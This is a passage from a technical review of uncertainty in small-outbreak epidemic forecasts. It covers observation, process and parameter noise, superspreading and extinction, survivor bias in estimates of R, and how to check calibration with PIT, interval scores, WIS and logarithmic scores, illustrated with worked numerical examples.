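$$\mathrm{Var}=\underbrace{q(1-q)\,I\hat R}_{\text{observation noise}}+\underbrace{q^2I\sigma^2}_{\text{process noise}}+\underbrace{q^2I^2\,\mathrm{se}(\hat R)^2}_{\text{parameter uncertainty}}$$

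With $q=0.5$ and the smaller outbreak, the three variance terms are 2.7, 2.7 and 3.2. The expected count is 5.4 and its standard deviation is 2.9, or 54% of the mean, compared with 45% when the office records every case. In the larger outbreak, the standard deviation is 17% of the mean, compared with 14% when the office records every case.

This kind of observation noise averages out as cases accumulate because the office misses or records each case independently, but a laboratory backlog affects all the week's cases together. If $q$ varies from one report to the next, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the relative spread is 58% in the smaller outbreak, with 11 expected cases, and 26% in the larger one, with 108. This variation hardly matters in the smaller outbreak but is the largest single source of error in the larger one.

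Missed cases also weaken the estimate of R. If an outbreak has successive counts of 20, 30 and 60 cases and the office records a constant tenth of them, its counts may well be 2, 3 and 6. The ratio is still right on average, because the reporting fraction cancels, but the standard error is back to 0.6.

The three-part formula assumes the model is correct. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* adds two more sources of uncertainty, the state of the epidemic at the start of the forecast and errors in the model's structure. Structural errors are harder to quantify because changing a model's inputs can't reveal a transmission route that the model omits. To find such omissions, researchers have to compare the model with independent data or other models.

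### Superspreading

The Poisson formula also assumes that infected people differ little in how many others they infect, but for several coronaviruses they differ a great deal. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* puts $k$, the dispersion parameter of the negative binomial offspring distribution, at about 0.1 for the original SARS-CoV-2 virus, 0.16 for SARS and 0.26 for MERS. When $k$ is 0.1, about a tenth of infected people cause 80% of new infections.

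When counts are overdispersed, the Poisson standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt\phi$, where $\phi$ is the ratio of the actual variance to the mean. Němcová and colleagues take this result from the theory of regression models. Because the standard error is too small, confidence intervals for R contain the true value too rarely. For an offspring distribution with mean 1.8 and the SARS value $k=0.16$, the variance is $1.8+1.8^2/0.16=22.05$, so $\phi$ is 12.25 and the standard error should be 3.5 times larger.

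For the outbreak of 2, 3 and 6 cases, the correction raises the standard error of R from 0.6 to 2.1, which is more than the estimate of R. It also raises the standard deviation of the next generation from 4.9 to 17, around a mean of 10.8. Process noise and parameter uncertainty grow by the same factor because both come from the offspring variance. An outbreak of 20, 30 and 60 cases with SARS-like superspreading is slightly harder to predict than one of 2, 3 and 6 cases without it, since the standard deviation is 50% of the mean in the larger outbreak and 45% in the smaller one.

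Forecasters can't get a usable estimate of $k$ from three generations of cases, so they have to take it from earlier outbreaks or related diseases. The form of the extra variance also matters. Němcová and colleagues compare two models. In the first, the variance is proportional to the mean, which they link to differences between individuals. In the second, the variance also contains the square of the mean, which they link to changes in R during the estimation period. Superspreading averages out in a large outbreak, but changes in R don't because they affect everyone at once. In the second model, the standard error of R depends mainly on the number of days or weeks observed, so a thousand cases in one week give an estimate only a little more precise than a hundred would.

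### Longer horizons

An error in R compounds with every generation. For the 6 current cases with Poisson offspring, parameter uncertainty makes up 55% of the variance one generation ahead and 86% three generations ahead. It also raises the mean forecast after three generations from the plug-in value of 35 to 48 when averaged over the possible values of R, because high values add more to the mean than low values take away.

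In a growing outbreak, early process noise has a lasting effect. *Epidemics with general generation interval distributions* (Miller, Davoudi and colleagues, 2009) uses the standard branching-process result that an outbreak with R above 1 either dies out or eventually grows as $Ce^{\phi t}$, where $\phi$ is a fixed growth rate and $C$ is a random number. Chance in the first few infections determines $C$. After that, the outbreak grows almost deterministically, but it stays larger or smaller than average by a constant factor.

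Miller and colleagues also estimate how large an outbreak has to be before its growth is effectively deterministic. If each infected person infects others at rate $\beta$ and recovers at rate $\gamma$, the square root of the number infected should be much larger than $(\beta+\gamma)/|\beta-\gamma|$. For $\beta=1.5$ and $\gamma=1$ (R = 1.5), the ratio is 5, so the number infected has to be many times 25. For an R of 3, it has to be only many times 4, so slower outbreaks remain unpredictable for longer.

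### Extinction and distributions with two peaks

An outbreak with few cases may also die out. One case's chain of infections ends if that case infects nobody, or infects one person whose chain dies out, or infects two people whose chains both die out, and so on. Adding the probabilities of these outcomes shows that the probability $p$ of the chain dying out satisfies $p=\mu(p)$, where $\mu$ is the generating function of the offspring distribution, as Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2020) describe in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*. If R is above 1, $p$ is the solution below 1. If the initial cases start independent chains, the probability that all the chains die out is $p$ raised to the number of initial cases.

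With 3 cases and R equal to 2, the result depends heavily on the offspring distribution:

| Offspring distribution | One case infects nobody | Next generation is empty | Outbreak eventually dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 14% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Negative binomial, $k=1$ | 33% | 3.7% | 12.5% |
| Negative binomial, $k=0.1$ | 74% | 40% | 71% |

The next generation averages 6 cases in every row. With $k=0.1$, there is a 40% chance of no cases, and the average is 10 when there are any.

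Plug-in forecasts can be less accurate about extinction than about the size of the next generation. For the outbreak of 2, 3 and 6 cases, fixing R at 1.8 with Poisson offspring gives a 0.04% chance that all 6 current chains die out. But the gamma distribution for R puts 7% of its probability below 1, where extinction is certain, and more just above 1, where extinction is common. Averaging over the whole distribution raises the chance to about 10%.

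The possibility of extinction also creates a peak at zero in the predictive distribution. If an outbreak starts from a single case, with R equal to 2 and Poisson offspring, then five generations later there is a 20% chance of no cases, a 0.6% chance of exactly one and a 0.8% chance of exactly two. The probabilities keep rising from there to a broad second peak. Exactly one case is unlikely because an outbreak that small usually either dies out or grows within a generation or two.

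In a finite population the second peak is narrower, because large outbreaks all run short of susceptible people at about the same point. Ali, Overton and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic epidemic models overestimate the basic reproduction number of observed outbreaks*, simulated 10,000 SIR outbreaks in a population of 10,000, each starting from one case with R equal to 1.5. The final sizes formed two groups. By standard formulas, about two thirds of such outbreaks die out early and the rest infect about 5,800 people each.

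A central 95% interval for the final size would run from 1 to about 6,100 infections and include thousands of sizes that almost never occur. The forecaster would do better to report a one-in-three chance of a large epidemic, and a range of roughly 5,500 to 6,200 infections if one occurs.

### Outbreaks that happened to grow

Estimates of R tend to be too high because health officials usually make them for outbreaks that have already grown. Rebuli, Bean and Ross (2018) point out in *Estimating the basic reproductive number during the early stages of an emerging epidemic* that a new outbreak generally goes unnoticed until it has become established, so outbreaks that die out early never enter the data.

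Czuppon and colleagues show that, among outbreaks that survive, transmission at the start is higher by a factor of $1+p$, where $p$ is the probability that an outbreak started by one case goes extinct. With an R of 1.3 and Poisson offspring, $p$ is 0.58, so the first case in a surviving outbreak infects 2.05 people on average. The factor falls towards 1 as the outbreak grows and extinction becomes unlikely. With 3 initial cases, the apparent R in the first generation is 1.43.

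Superspreading makes the bias from seeing only surviving outbreaks much worse. Starting from 3 cases with R equal to 2 and $k=0.1$, the next generation averages 6 cases across all outbreaks but 16 among the 29% that survive, which gives an apparent R of 5.5.

Ali and colleagues measured the bias by fitting deterministic SIR and SIS models (in the SIS model, people become susceptible again after recovery) to simulated outbreaks. They fitted each model to a million large outbreaks that started from one case with R equal to 1.5, and treated the recovery rate as known. The estimates of R were too high on average for both models. A deterministic model describes the average of all outbreaks, including those that die out, so it fits a surviving outbreak's fast start only with a higher R.

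Their correction replaces the usual growth equation with one for outbreaks that have not died out:

$$\frac{d\langle i\rangle}{dt}=(\beta-\gamma)\langle i\rangle+\gamma\,q_1\langle i\rangle$$

Here $\langle i\rangle$ is the average number infected and $q_1$ is the probability that exactly one person is infected. The extra term cancels the recoveries that would have ended the outbreak. With one initial case, $q_1$ starts at 1 and the initial growth rate is $\beta$ instead of $\beta-\gamma$, so growth starts three times as fast in this example. As the outbreak grows, $q_1$ goes to zero and the equation reduces to the usual one. Estimates from the corrected model centred on 1.5. Starting the fit once enough people are infected to make extinction unlikely also removes the problem, but by then the early period has passed.

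This selection for surviving outbreaks can bias a forecast in either direction. A forecaster who estimates R from the fast early growth will predict too many cases, while one who uses a deterministic model with the true R and date of first infection will predict too few. When R is 1.3, the average surviving outbreak is eventually 2.4 times as large as the deterministic curve, according to the formula of Czuppon and colleagues. At their growth rate for COVID-19 under restrictions, this puts it about two and a half weeks ahead of the curve. Adding process noise around the deterministic curve would widen the interval but leave it centred too low for an outbreak known to have survived.

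### Penn and colleagues' variance equation

Penn and colleagues give the most general argument for including process noise. They use a continuous-time branching process in which an infected person causes infection events at a rate $\rho(t)\,\nu(u)$, where $\rho$ is a population-wide rate closely related to R, and $\nu$ describes how infectious the person is $u$ days after infection. Each event infects $Y$ people. In the Poisson version $Y$ is always 1, while larger values allow superspreading. The infectious period has density $g$, and $G(u)$ is the probability that it has ended by day $u$.

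Let $M(t,l)$ and $V(t,l)$ be the mean and variance of the number of people infected at time $t$ in an outbreak that began with one infection at time $l$, and let $T=t-l$. Two abbreviations make the equation shorter. Write $w(u)=\rho(l+u)\,\nu(u)\,[1-G(u)]$ for the rate at which the first case causes infection events on day $u$, allowing for the chance of recovery by then. Write $A(u)$ for the expected number of infected descendants at time $t$ if the first case stays infectious for $u$ days. Then

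$$\begin{aligned}V(t,l)={}&\Big\{[1-G(T)]\,[1+A(T)]^2+\int_0^T A(u)^2g(u)\,du-M(t,l)^2\Big\}\\&+\int_0^T M(t,l+u)^2\,E(Y^2)\,w(u)\,du\;+\int_0^T V(t,l+u)\,w(u)\,du\end{aligned}$$

The part in braces is the variance due to the length of the infectious period, calculated by comparing the expected outcome for each possible length with the overall mean. The integral containing $E(Y^2)$ accounts for how many people the first case infects and when, and superspreading makes it larger. The last integral adds up the variances of the outbreaks that those people start. Because $V$ appears on both sides, random variation early in the outbreak contributes to the variance at every later date. The two-term formula for generations has no counterpart to the part in braces, because it treats everyone's infectious period as a single time step.

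The equation also shows why, once the first case has certainly recovered, the variance exceeds the mean even with Poisson offspring. The part in braces is a variance, so it can't be negative. With $Y=1$, the other two integrals add up to an average of $Z^2$, where $Z$ is the number infected in an outbreak started by one of the first case's contacts. $Z$ is a whole number, so $Z^2$ is at least $Z$, and the average of $Z$ over the same rates is $M$. The variance is therefore at least $M$, and strictly larger if anyone other than the first case and that person's direct contacts could be infected at time $t$. Penn and colleagues also prove the result without assuming that the first case has recovered, if they leave that case out of the count.

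### SARS in Hong Kong and COVID-19 in the UK

Penn and colleagues applied the model to daily counts of people who developed SARS symptoms in Hong Kong in 2003. They let $\rho$ vary from day to day and estimated it from 114 days of data. The fitted curve, which included only parameter uncertainty, stayed close to the counts. They then examined how the epidemic might have developed from the start if transmission had followed the upper or lower limit of the estimates. At the upper limit, the outbreak could have died out or grown to more than six times its actual size, while the worst outcome at the lower limit was about the size of the real epidemic.

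They also made a forecast from day 60, with $\rho$ fixed at 0.38 or 0.83, the limits of its 95% interval. Including process noise made the forecast uncertainty 1.3 times as large, a much smaller effect than the sixfold figure, and the observed outcome fell inside the narrower range without process noise. The sixfold range describes what could have happened from the first case onwards, at an unfavourable value of $\rho$, whereas the forecast starts after two months of known cases.

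The UK example is closer to an early forecast. Penn and colleagues simulated COVID-19 from 31 January to 16 March 2020, assuming that no reliable death counts were available. They used parameters that were largely known by the end of that period: an R between 2 and 4, a death rate of 0.9% of infections, and a dispersion parameter of 0.53. The range from parameter uncertainty alone contained the true number of deaths. Adding process noise extended the range to more than four times that number. Even if all transmission had stopped on 17 March, deaths among people already infected could have taken the total to 2.5 times the deaths that occurred.

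Penn and colleagues conclude that forecasts based only on parameter uncertainty greatly understate the risk of a very large epidemic. Their mathematics supports the claim that such forecasts are too narrow, but their two examples are weaker evidence of how much wider the forecasts should be. The outcome fell inside the narrower range both times, and two outcomes can't show whether the wider ranges have the right width. The model also assumes that people mix at random, which Penn and colleagues say overstates the uncertainty, and it omits cultural and behavioural differences that could increase it.

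They add that process noise would matter less if $\rho$ stayed above 1 for a sustained period, but they consider this rare because interventions, changes in behaviour and growing immunity tend to keep $\rho$ near 1. The branching formula shows the size of this effect for an outbreak with 60 initial cases, a known R and Poisson offspring. If R is 1.8, the standard deviation is 10% of the mean after one generation and 14% after five, and it hardly rises after that. If R is 0.8, it rises from 14% to 41% over the same period and keeps rising, because the outbreak shrinks to a size at which single infections matter.

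A new outbreak with a high R is the exception they describe, but forecasts for it still have to allow for process noise. In the UK simulation, R was at least 2 for more than six weeks, and process noise still widened the range considerably. Growth stops the relative spread from increasing much further, but it doesn't undo the head start or delay that chance gave the outbreak when few people were infected.

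## How to test whether intervals are calibrated

A single outcome can't show whether an interval had the right width. If a forecaster gives a 95% interval of 0 to 7 cases and 9 occur, the model may be wrong, or this may be one of the rare misses the forecaster allowed for. An evaluator therefore has to compare many forecasts with their outcomes. This is difficult for small outbreaks because they yield few forecasts, and some standard checks give misleading results when counts are low.

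### Coverage at several levels

The simplest check is to count how many outcomes fall inside the intervals, but checking one level isn't enough because different errors can produce the same coverage. For example, two forecasters who issue normal predictive distributions could both have 95% intervals that contain the outcome only 80% of the time. One uses standard deviations that are 65% of the correct size, while the other uses the correct standard deviation but centres every forecast 1.12 standard deviations too low.

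| | Too narrow | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 80% | 80% |
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 34% | 29% |
| Outcomes above the upper 95% limit | 10% | 20% |
| Outcomes below the lower 95% limit | 10% | 0.1% |

The two faults are hard to tell apart from interval coverage alone, but easy to tell apart when the lower and upper ends are checked separately. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking individual quantiles for this reason.

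### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) checks calibration at every interval level at once. Let $F(x)$ be the predictive probability of $x$ cases or fewer. For each forecast, the evaluator computes $F$ at the count that occurred. If the forecasts are right and the outcome is continuous, a tenth of these values lie below 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, so their histogram is flat. If the intervals are too narrow, too many outcomes fall in the tails of the forecasts and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle. Bias usually makes it slope.

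Counts break this rule. If two cases have an R of 1.5 and Poisson offspring, the next generation is Poisson with mean 3, and $F$ can take only the values 0.05, 0.20, 0.42, 0.65 and so on. Even when the forecast is exactly right, the values average 0.58 instead of 0.5. The remedy is to spread each value at random over the step that belongs to the observed count:

$$u=F(x-1)+v\,[F(x)-F(x-1)]$$

Here $v$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $F(-1)=0$. If 2 cases occur, $u$ lies anywhere between 0.20 and 0.42. With this change, correct forecasts give a flat histogram again. (Anyone who programs the formula should know that both Bosse and colleagues and Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, print it with $F(x)$ as the first term, which can give values above 1.)

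The evaluator must also keep the outcome out of the data used to make the forecast. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) explains that fitting a model to an observation pulls its PIT value towards 0.5. The pull is strong in a short series. In the outbreak of 2, 3 and 6 cases, a forecaster who had seen only the first two generations would have estimated R at 1.5 and expected 4.5 cases in the third. The observed count of 6 then has a PIT value between 0.70 and 0.83. If the evaluator instead uses the later estimate of 1.8, which includes those 6 cases, the range drops to 0.55 to 0.70 and the forecast looks better than it was.

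### Bias and sharpness

Funk and colleagues measure the bias of a single forecast as

$$B=1-[F(x)+F(x-1)]$$

It runs from −1, when all the predictive probability lies below the outcome, to 1, when all of it lies above. For the Poisson forecast with mean 3, an outcome of 5 gives −0.73 and an outcome of 1 gives 0.75. A single value of this size is not unusual, but an average far from zero over many forecasts indicates a systematic error.

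Sharpness depends only on the forecast, and the average width of the intervals measures it well enough. Funk and colleagues use the median distance of the predicted counts from their median, divided by 0.675 so that it equals the standard deviation when the distribution is normal. This measure is unreliable at very low counts. For example, if R is 2 and superspreading is strong ($k=0.1$), a single case has a 74% chance of infecting nobody. The median number of new infections and the median distance from it are then both zero, so the forecast appears perfectly sharp even though its standard deviation is 6.5.

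### Scores

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into one number. The rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report the distribution they believe in, so they gain nothing by overstating or understating their uncertainty. The four rules below are proper, with lower scores better. (Some authors reverse the sign of the logarithmic score.)

The interval score needs only the lower limit $L$ and upper limit $U$ of a central interval with stated probability $1-\alpha$:

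$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha=(U-L)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(L-x)\,\mathbf 1(x<L)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(x-U)\,\mathbf 1(x>U)$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The penalty for a 95% interval is therefore its width plus 40 points for every case by which the outcome falls outside it. For the outbreak of 2, 3 and 6 cases, the plug-in interval of 5 to 18 has a penalty of 13 points if it contains the outcome, and the interval that allows for uncertainty about R, 3 to 22, has a penalty of 19. If 20 cases occur, the penalties are 93 and 19. Averaged over the negative binomial distribution that includes uncertainty about R, the penalty is 28.6 points for the plug-in interval and 22.5 for the wider one.

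Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe a weighted interval score (WIS) for forecasters who report a median $m$ and $K$ intervals:

$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\Big(\tfrac12|x-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\Big)$$

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams in the United States, asked for a median and 11 intervals. This example uses two intervals to show how the score works. The Poisson forecast with mean 3 has a median of 3, a 50% interval of 2 to 4 and a 95% interval of 0 to 7. If 9 cases occur, the score is 4.27, of which 0.27 comes from the width of the intervals and 4.00 from predicting too few cases.

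With many evenly spaced intervals, the WIS approaches the ranked probability score, which uses the whole distribution:

$$\mathrm{RPS}=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\big[F(k)-\mathbf 1(k\ge x)\big]^2$$

The ranked probability score compares the predicted cumulative probabilities with a step from 0 to 1 at the observed count. If the forecast is a single number, the score equals the absolute error. As Lauer and colleagues note about its continuous version, extra spread worsens the score of an unbiased forecast but can improve the score of a biased one.

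The logarithmic score is $-\ln p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the exact count observed. The score is infinite if that probability was zero. This can easily happen when a forecaster estimates the probabilities from 1,000 simulated outbreaks, because the real outbreak may end with a count that none of them produced. FluSight, an American influenza forecasting contest, capped the score for this reason, but Bracher and colleagues point out that the cap makes the score improper.

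The next table compares the Poisson forecast with one that has the same mean of 3 but allows for superspreading ($k=0.5$), which raises the variance from 3 to 12.

| | Poisson, 3 occur | Poisson, 9 occur | Superspreading, 3 occur | Superspreading, 9 occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 0 to 7 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 12 | 0 to 12 |
| PIT range | 0.42 to 0.65 | 0.996 to 0.999 | 0.58 to 0.68 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
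| Bias | −0.07 | −0.995 | −0.26 | −0.87 |
| Interval score (95%) | 7 | 87 | 12 | 12 |
| WIS (two intervals) | 0.27 | 4.27 | 0.72 | 3.92 |
| RPS | 0.39 | 5.05 | 0.82 | 4.74 |
| Logarithmic score | 1.50 | 5.91 | 2.25 | 3.98 |

The scores rank the two forecasts in the same order each time but differ in how large a gap they show. When 9 cases occur, the superspreading forecast's WIS is only 8% lower than the Poisson forecast's, and its RPS only 6% lower. The Poisson forecast's logarithmic score is worse by almost 2 points, because it gave the outcome a seventh of the probability that the superspreading forecast did.

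The logarithmic score and the WIS can also rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two negative binomial forecasts, one with mean 60 and standard deviation 31, the other with mean 80 and standard deviation 27, when 190 cases occur. The first forecast has the better logarithmic score (9.37 against 9.69, where lower is better) because it gave slightly more probability to exactly 190. The second has the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is also better) because it was closer to 190. A hospital that planned for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second. Both are far too few, but 128 is better, so the WIS suits this decision. The logarithmic score is the safer choice if the main worry is a forecast that gives almost no probability to a disaster.

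### Sharpness subject to calibration

A calibrated forecast can still be of little use. Suppose that there are 2 current cases in half of all weeks and 20 in the other half, and that the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution with mean R = 1.5. The next generation averages 3 cases or 30. Forecaster A ignores the current count and always issues the 95% interval 1 to 39, which contains the outcome 95% of the time. Forecaster B uses the current count but believes that R is 1.8, and so issues 0 to 8 when there are 2 cases and 25 to 48 when there are 20. These intervals contain the outcome 92% of the time overall, but 84% of the time when there are 20 current cases.

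Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, so sharpness only decides between forecasts that are calibrated. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) still uses this rule. Under it, forecaster B fails and forecaster A passes, although A's range of 1 to 39 is too wide for planning.

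The scores, however, favor B. The interval score averages about 42 for A and 25 for B, and B's logarithmic score is better by 0.40 per forecast. A proper score guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score. When two forecasts are both imperfect, the less calibrated one can score better if its extra sharpness outweighs a moderate calibration error. Whether B's forecasts are good enough depends on their use. They are far more informative than A's, but a hospital that relied on the stated 95% would see outcomes fall outside the intervals more often than it expected, so an evaluator should report coverage alongside the score.

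A flat PIT histogram doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. Gneiting and colleagues simulate 10,000 days on which the outcome is normal with variance 1 around a mean that changes daily. One forecaster, based on an example by Thomas Hamill, knows each day's mean but randomly shifts the forecast up or down by half a unit or makes it too wide. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors cancel and the histogram is almost flat. A second forecaster ignores the daily mean and always issues the long-run distribution, which is perfectly calibrated in the PIT sense. The expected logarithmic scores, where lower is better, are 1.52 for the first forecaster, 1.77 for the second and 1.42 for the true distribution. An evaluator can catch errors that cancel by splitting the forecasts into groups, such as growing and shrinking outbreaks, and checking each group separately.

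### Low counts widen the intervals

Because counts are whole numbers, central intervals usually hold more than their stated probability. The excess is large when counts are low. These are the probabilities inside the central intervals of a Poisson distribution with mean 3:

| Stated level | Interval | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 to 4 | 61.6% |
| 80% | 1 to 5 | 86.6% |
| 90% | 1 to 6 | 91.7% |
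| 95% | 0 to 7 | 98.8% |

The excess at the 95% level is below one percentage point when the mean is 300, but at a mean of 3 it is large enough to hide a serious fault. Suppose the forecaster assumes Poisson counts with a variance of 3, but the true distribution is negative binomial with a variance of 6. The forecaster's 95% interval, 0 to 7, then contains 94.5% of outcomes, so the forecast appears well calibrated even though it assumes only half the true variance.

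A fair test compares the share of counts that fall inside the intervals with the probability that the model gives to those intervals, rather than with their nominal level. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (Huang, 2026) does this for weekly reports of four diseases in the 47 prefectures of Japan from 2012 to 2024. The sparsest is amebiasis, an intestinal infection, with no cases in 78% of prefecture-weeks. Its nominal 50% intervals contained 87.7% of the counts one week ahead, slightly below the model probability of 88.2%. For syphilis, the nominal 95% intervals contained 98.1% of the counts, also slightly below the model probability of 98.5%.

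Ranking models by how close their coverage is to the stated level can therefore favour the wrong one. For syphilis, a crude method that adds past fluctuations to the latest count had exactly 95% coverage over horizons of one to four weeks, but the worst WIS of the six methods, 0.69. Huang's model had the best WIS, 0.50, and 98% coverage.

Low counts also cause problems for measures of single-number forecasts. *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting* finds the mean absolute error unsuitable for the low counts of slow-selling goods. The median minimises this error. If zero has a probability of 78%, the median is zero, so always forecasting zero gives the lowest expected error.

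### Few forecasts, and forecasts that overlap

Twenty weekly forecasts are a good haul from a small outbreak, but they reveal little about coverage. If a forecaster's 95% intervals really contain only 80% of outcomes, the chance that at least 19 of 20 succeed is

$$0.8^{20}+20\times0.2\times0.8^{19}=0.069$$

A forecaster whose intervals have 95% coverage does at least this well 74% of the time. Smaller errors in coverage take much more data to detect. An evaluator needs about 150 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true coverage of 90% instead of 95%, while wrongly rejecting a calibrated forecaster only 5% of the time.

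Successive forecasts are seldom independent. A forecast of total cases over the next four weeks shares three of those weeks with the forecast issued a week later. If each week contributes an independent error of the same size, the errors of forecasts issued one, two and three weeks apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Twenty such forecasts provide about as much information on average bias as five independent ones. Forecasts for separate weeks also share errors, because one wrong estimate of R affects them all.

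Researchers disagree about whether to use formal tests of calibration. Funk and colleagues tested whether the randomised PIT values of their Ebola forecasts for Sierra Leone were uniform, and treated a p-value of 0.01 or less as good evidence of miscalibration. Three years later, Bosse and colleagues, a team that includes Funk, advised against such tests in most applied work. They argue that correlation between forecasts violates the tests' assumptions, and that the tests are too sensitive to slight deviations to be of much use for comparing models. In a small outbreak with only ten or twenty forecasts, a high p-value may mean only that the test had too little power to detect miscalibration.

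The same dependence affects comparisons between two forecasters. Bosse and colleagues suggest averaging all scores from one forecast date before testing. Bracher and colleagues note that the most common test of a difference in scores has no widely accepted extension to forecasts for several places at once. Another solution is the block bootstrap, which resamples runs of consecutive weeks to preserve the dependence within each run. Huang uses blocks of eight weeks. His 677 weeks contain about 85 such blocks, but a 20-week outbreak contains only two and a half, so this method doesn't solve the problem for a short series.

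Pooling outbreaks gives more forecasts to test, but it biases the test if the evaluator keeps only outbreaks that grew. With 3 current cases, R equal to 2 and $k=0.1$, the chance of no new cases in the next generation is 40%. If the collection contains only outbreaks with further cases, a forecaster who reports this chance will score worse than one who rules out extinction, by 0.51 points of logarithmic score per forecast. To avoid this, the evaluator has to choose outbreaks using only what forecasters knew at the time.

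### Large counts dominate the average score

The RPS and WIS are in units of cases, so they grow with the outbreak. For a correct forecast that is roughly normal, the expected RPS is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt\pi$. A correct Poisson forecast has an expected RPS of about 1.1 when its mean is 4 and about 11 when its mean is 400. The gap is wider if the variance grows with the square of the mean. An average over a whole epidemic therefore mostly reflects performance near the peak and is little affected by the early weeks.

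Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring. A forecast of 20 when 10 occur then receives the same penalty as a forecast of 2,000 when 1,000 occur. The error on this scale equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast, and the growth rate is close to what an early forecaster is trying to estimate. The raw scale also penalizes underestimates of growth less than overestimates. If a forecaster misjudges weekly growth by 0.2 over four weeks, the penalty for an underestimate is only $e^{-0.8}$, or 45%, of the penalty for an equal overestimate.

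One study rescored two-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths from seven models in 32 European locations. On the raw scale, the largest penalties fell on models that missed the downturn after a peak. On the logarithmic scale, missing the start of a rise was penalized more heavily. Changing the scale had little effect on rankings for individual forecasts but considerably changed rankings by average score, although the combined forecast of all the teams ranked first on both scales.

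Bosse and colleagues add 1 to every count before taking logarithms, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In a small outbreak, the score depends heavily on this arbitrary constant. The penalty for forecasting 1 case when none occur is 0.69 if the constant is 1, 0.10 if it is 10 and 6.9 if it is 0.001. In the European data, a constant of 0.001 gave the smallest locations the largest weight in the average. Early forecasts often put much of their probability on zero, and such forecasts also look too wide after the transformation.

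For low counts with nearly Poisson variation, the square root is probably a better transformation than the logarithm. It accepts zeros, and Bosse and colleagues show that it makes the expected score of a correct Poisson forecast about 0.28 whatever the mean, though the approximation is weakest at very low means. It did worse than the logarithm on the European data, where the spread of the errors grew almost in proportion to the counts. With either function, the evaluator has to transform the forecasts and observations before scoring. Taking the logarithm of the finished score makes it improper, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues this rewarded overconfident models. The logarithmic score doesn't require choosing a transformation, because a change of scale leaves the differences between forecasters' scores unchanged.

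### Calibrated districts and a miscalibrated total

A health ministry may want an interval for the whole country as well as for each district. Huang's model was well calibrated for single prefectures, as the syphilis and amebiasis figures show, and it treats prefectures as independent once their past counts are given. Adding up the 47 predictive distributions on that assumption gave these results for national totals one week ahead:

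| Disease | Coverage of national 95% intervals | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| Syphilis | 83% | 92% |
| Enterohaemorrhagic *E. coli* | 86% | 96% |
| Legionellosis | 81% | 93% |
| Amebiasis | 92% | 95% |

Public holidays explain part of the failure for syphilis. Reports drop in every prefecture at once around New Year, in early May and in mid-August. The national interval contained the total in only 41% of the 63 weeks in these periods, compared with 87% of the other weeks.

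The rest comes from correlations that look negligible. If $n$ counts have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their total has variance

$$n\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

For syphilis, the average correlation between the errors of two prefectures was 0.024. This is too small to notice when comparing two prefectures, but with 47 the factor in brackets is 2.1, so assuming independence leaves out more than half the variance of the total. In a simulation with ten sites, Huang raised the correlation from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.9. Coverage for single counts stayed at 97%, while coverage for the total fell from 95% to 61% and then to 49%.

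Huang's correction widens each national interval according to how much earlier totals differed from their forecasts, making the intervals 1.2 to 1.5 times as wide. The method needs a long record of past errors, which a new outbreak doesn't have. His forecasts also use finalised counts of established diseases, with reports going back to 1999. Districts in a new outbreak may well be more closely linked, since infections spread between them and a single laboratory may test for all of them.

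An evaluator can test the joint forecast directly. Bracher and Held (2020), in *Endemic-epidemic models with discrete-time serial interval distributions for infectious disease prediction*, forecast viral gastroenteritis in the twelve districts of Berlin. In their model, the district forecasts are independent one week ahead but dependent further ahead, because cases in one district raise the expected number in others. Bracher and Held score all twelve districts together with a multivariate logarithmic score, which uses the forecast probability of the whole set of observed counts.

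Suppose two districts always have the same number of cases, either 0 or 10 with equal probability. A forecaster who gives the correct probabilities for each district but assumes the districts are independent assigns every actual outcome a probability of 0.25 and scores 1.39. A forecaster who knows that the counts always match assigns it 0.5 and scores 0.69. The first forecaster also assigns a probability of 0.5 to a total of 10 cases, which never occurs.

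## Simulated outbreaks in which the truth is known

Researchers never learn the true R of a real outbreak, so they cannot check directly whether a confidence interval for R contained it. In a simulation, they choose R, generate many outbreaks, give the estimation method only the case counts, and see how often its intervals contain the chosen value. Simulation also solves the shortage of forecasts, because it can supply many outbreaks that are independent, unlike successive weeks of one epidemic. With 500 simulated outbreaks and a true coverage of 95%, the measured coverage is accurate to about two percentage points.

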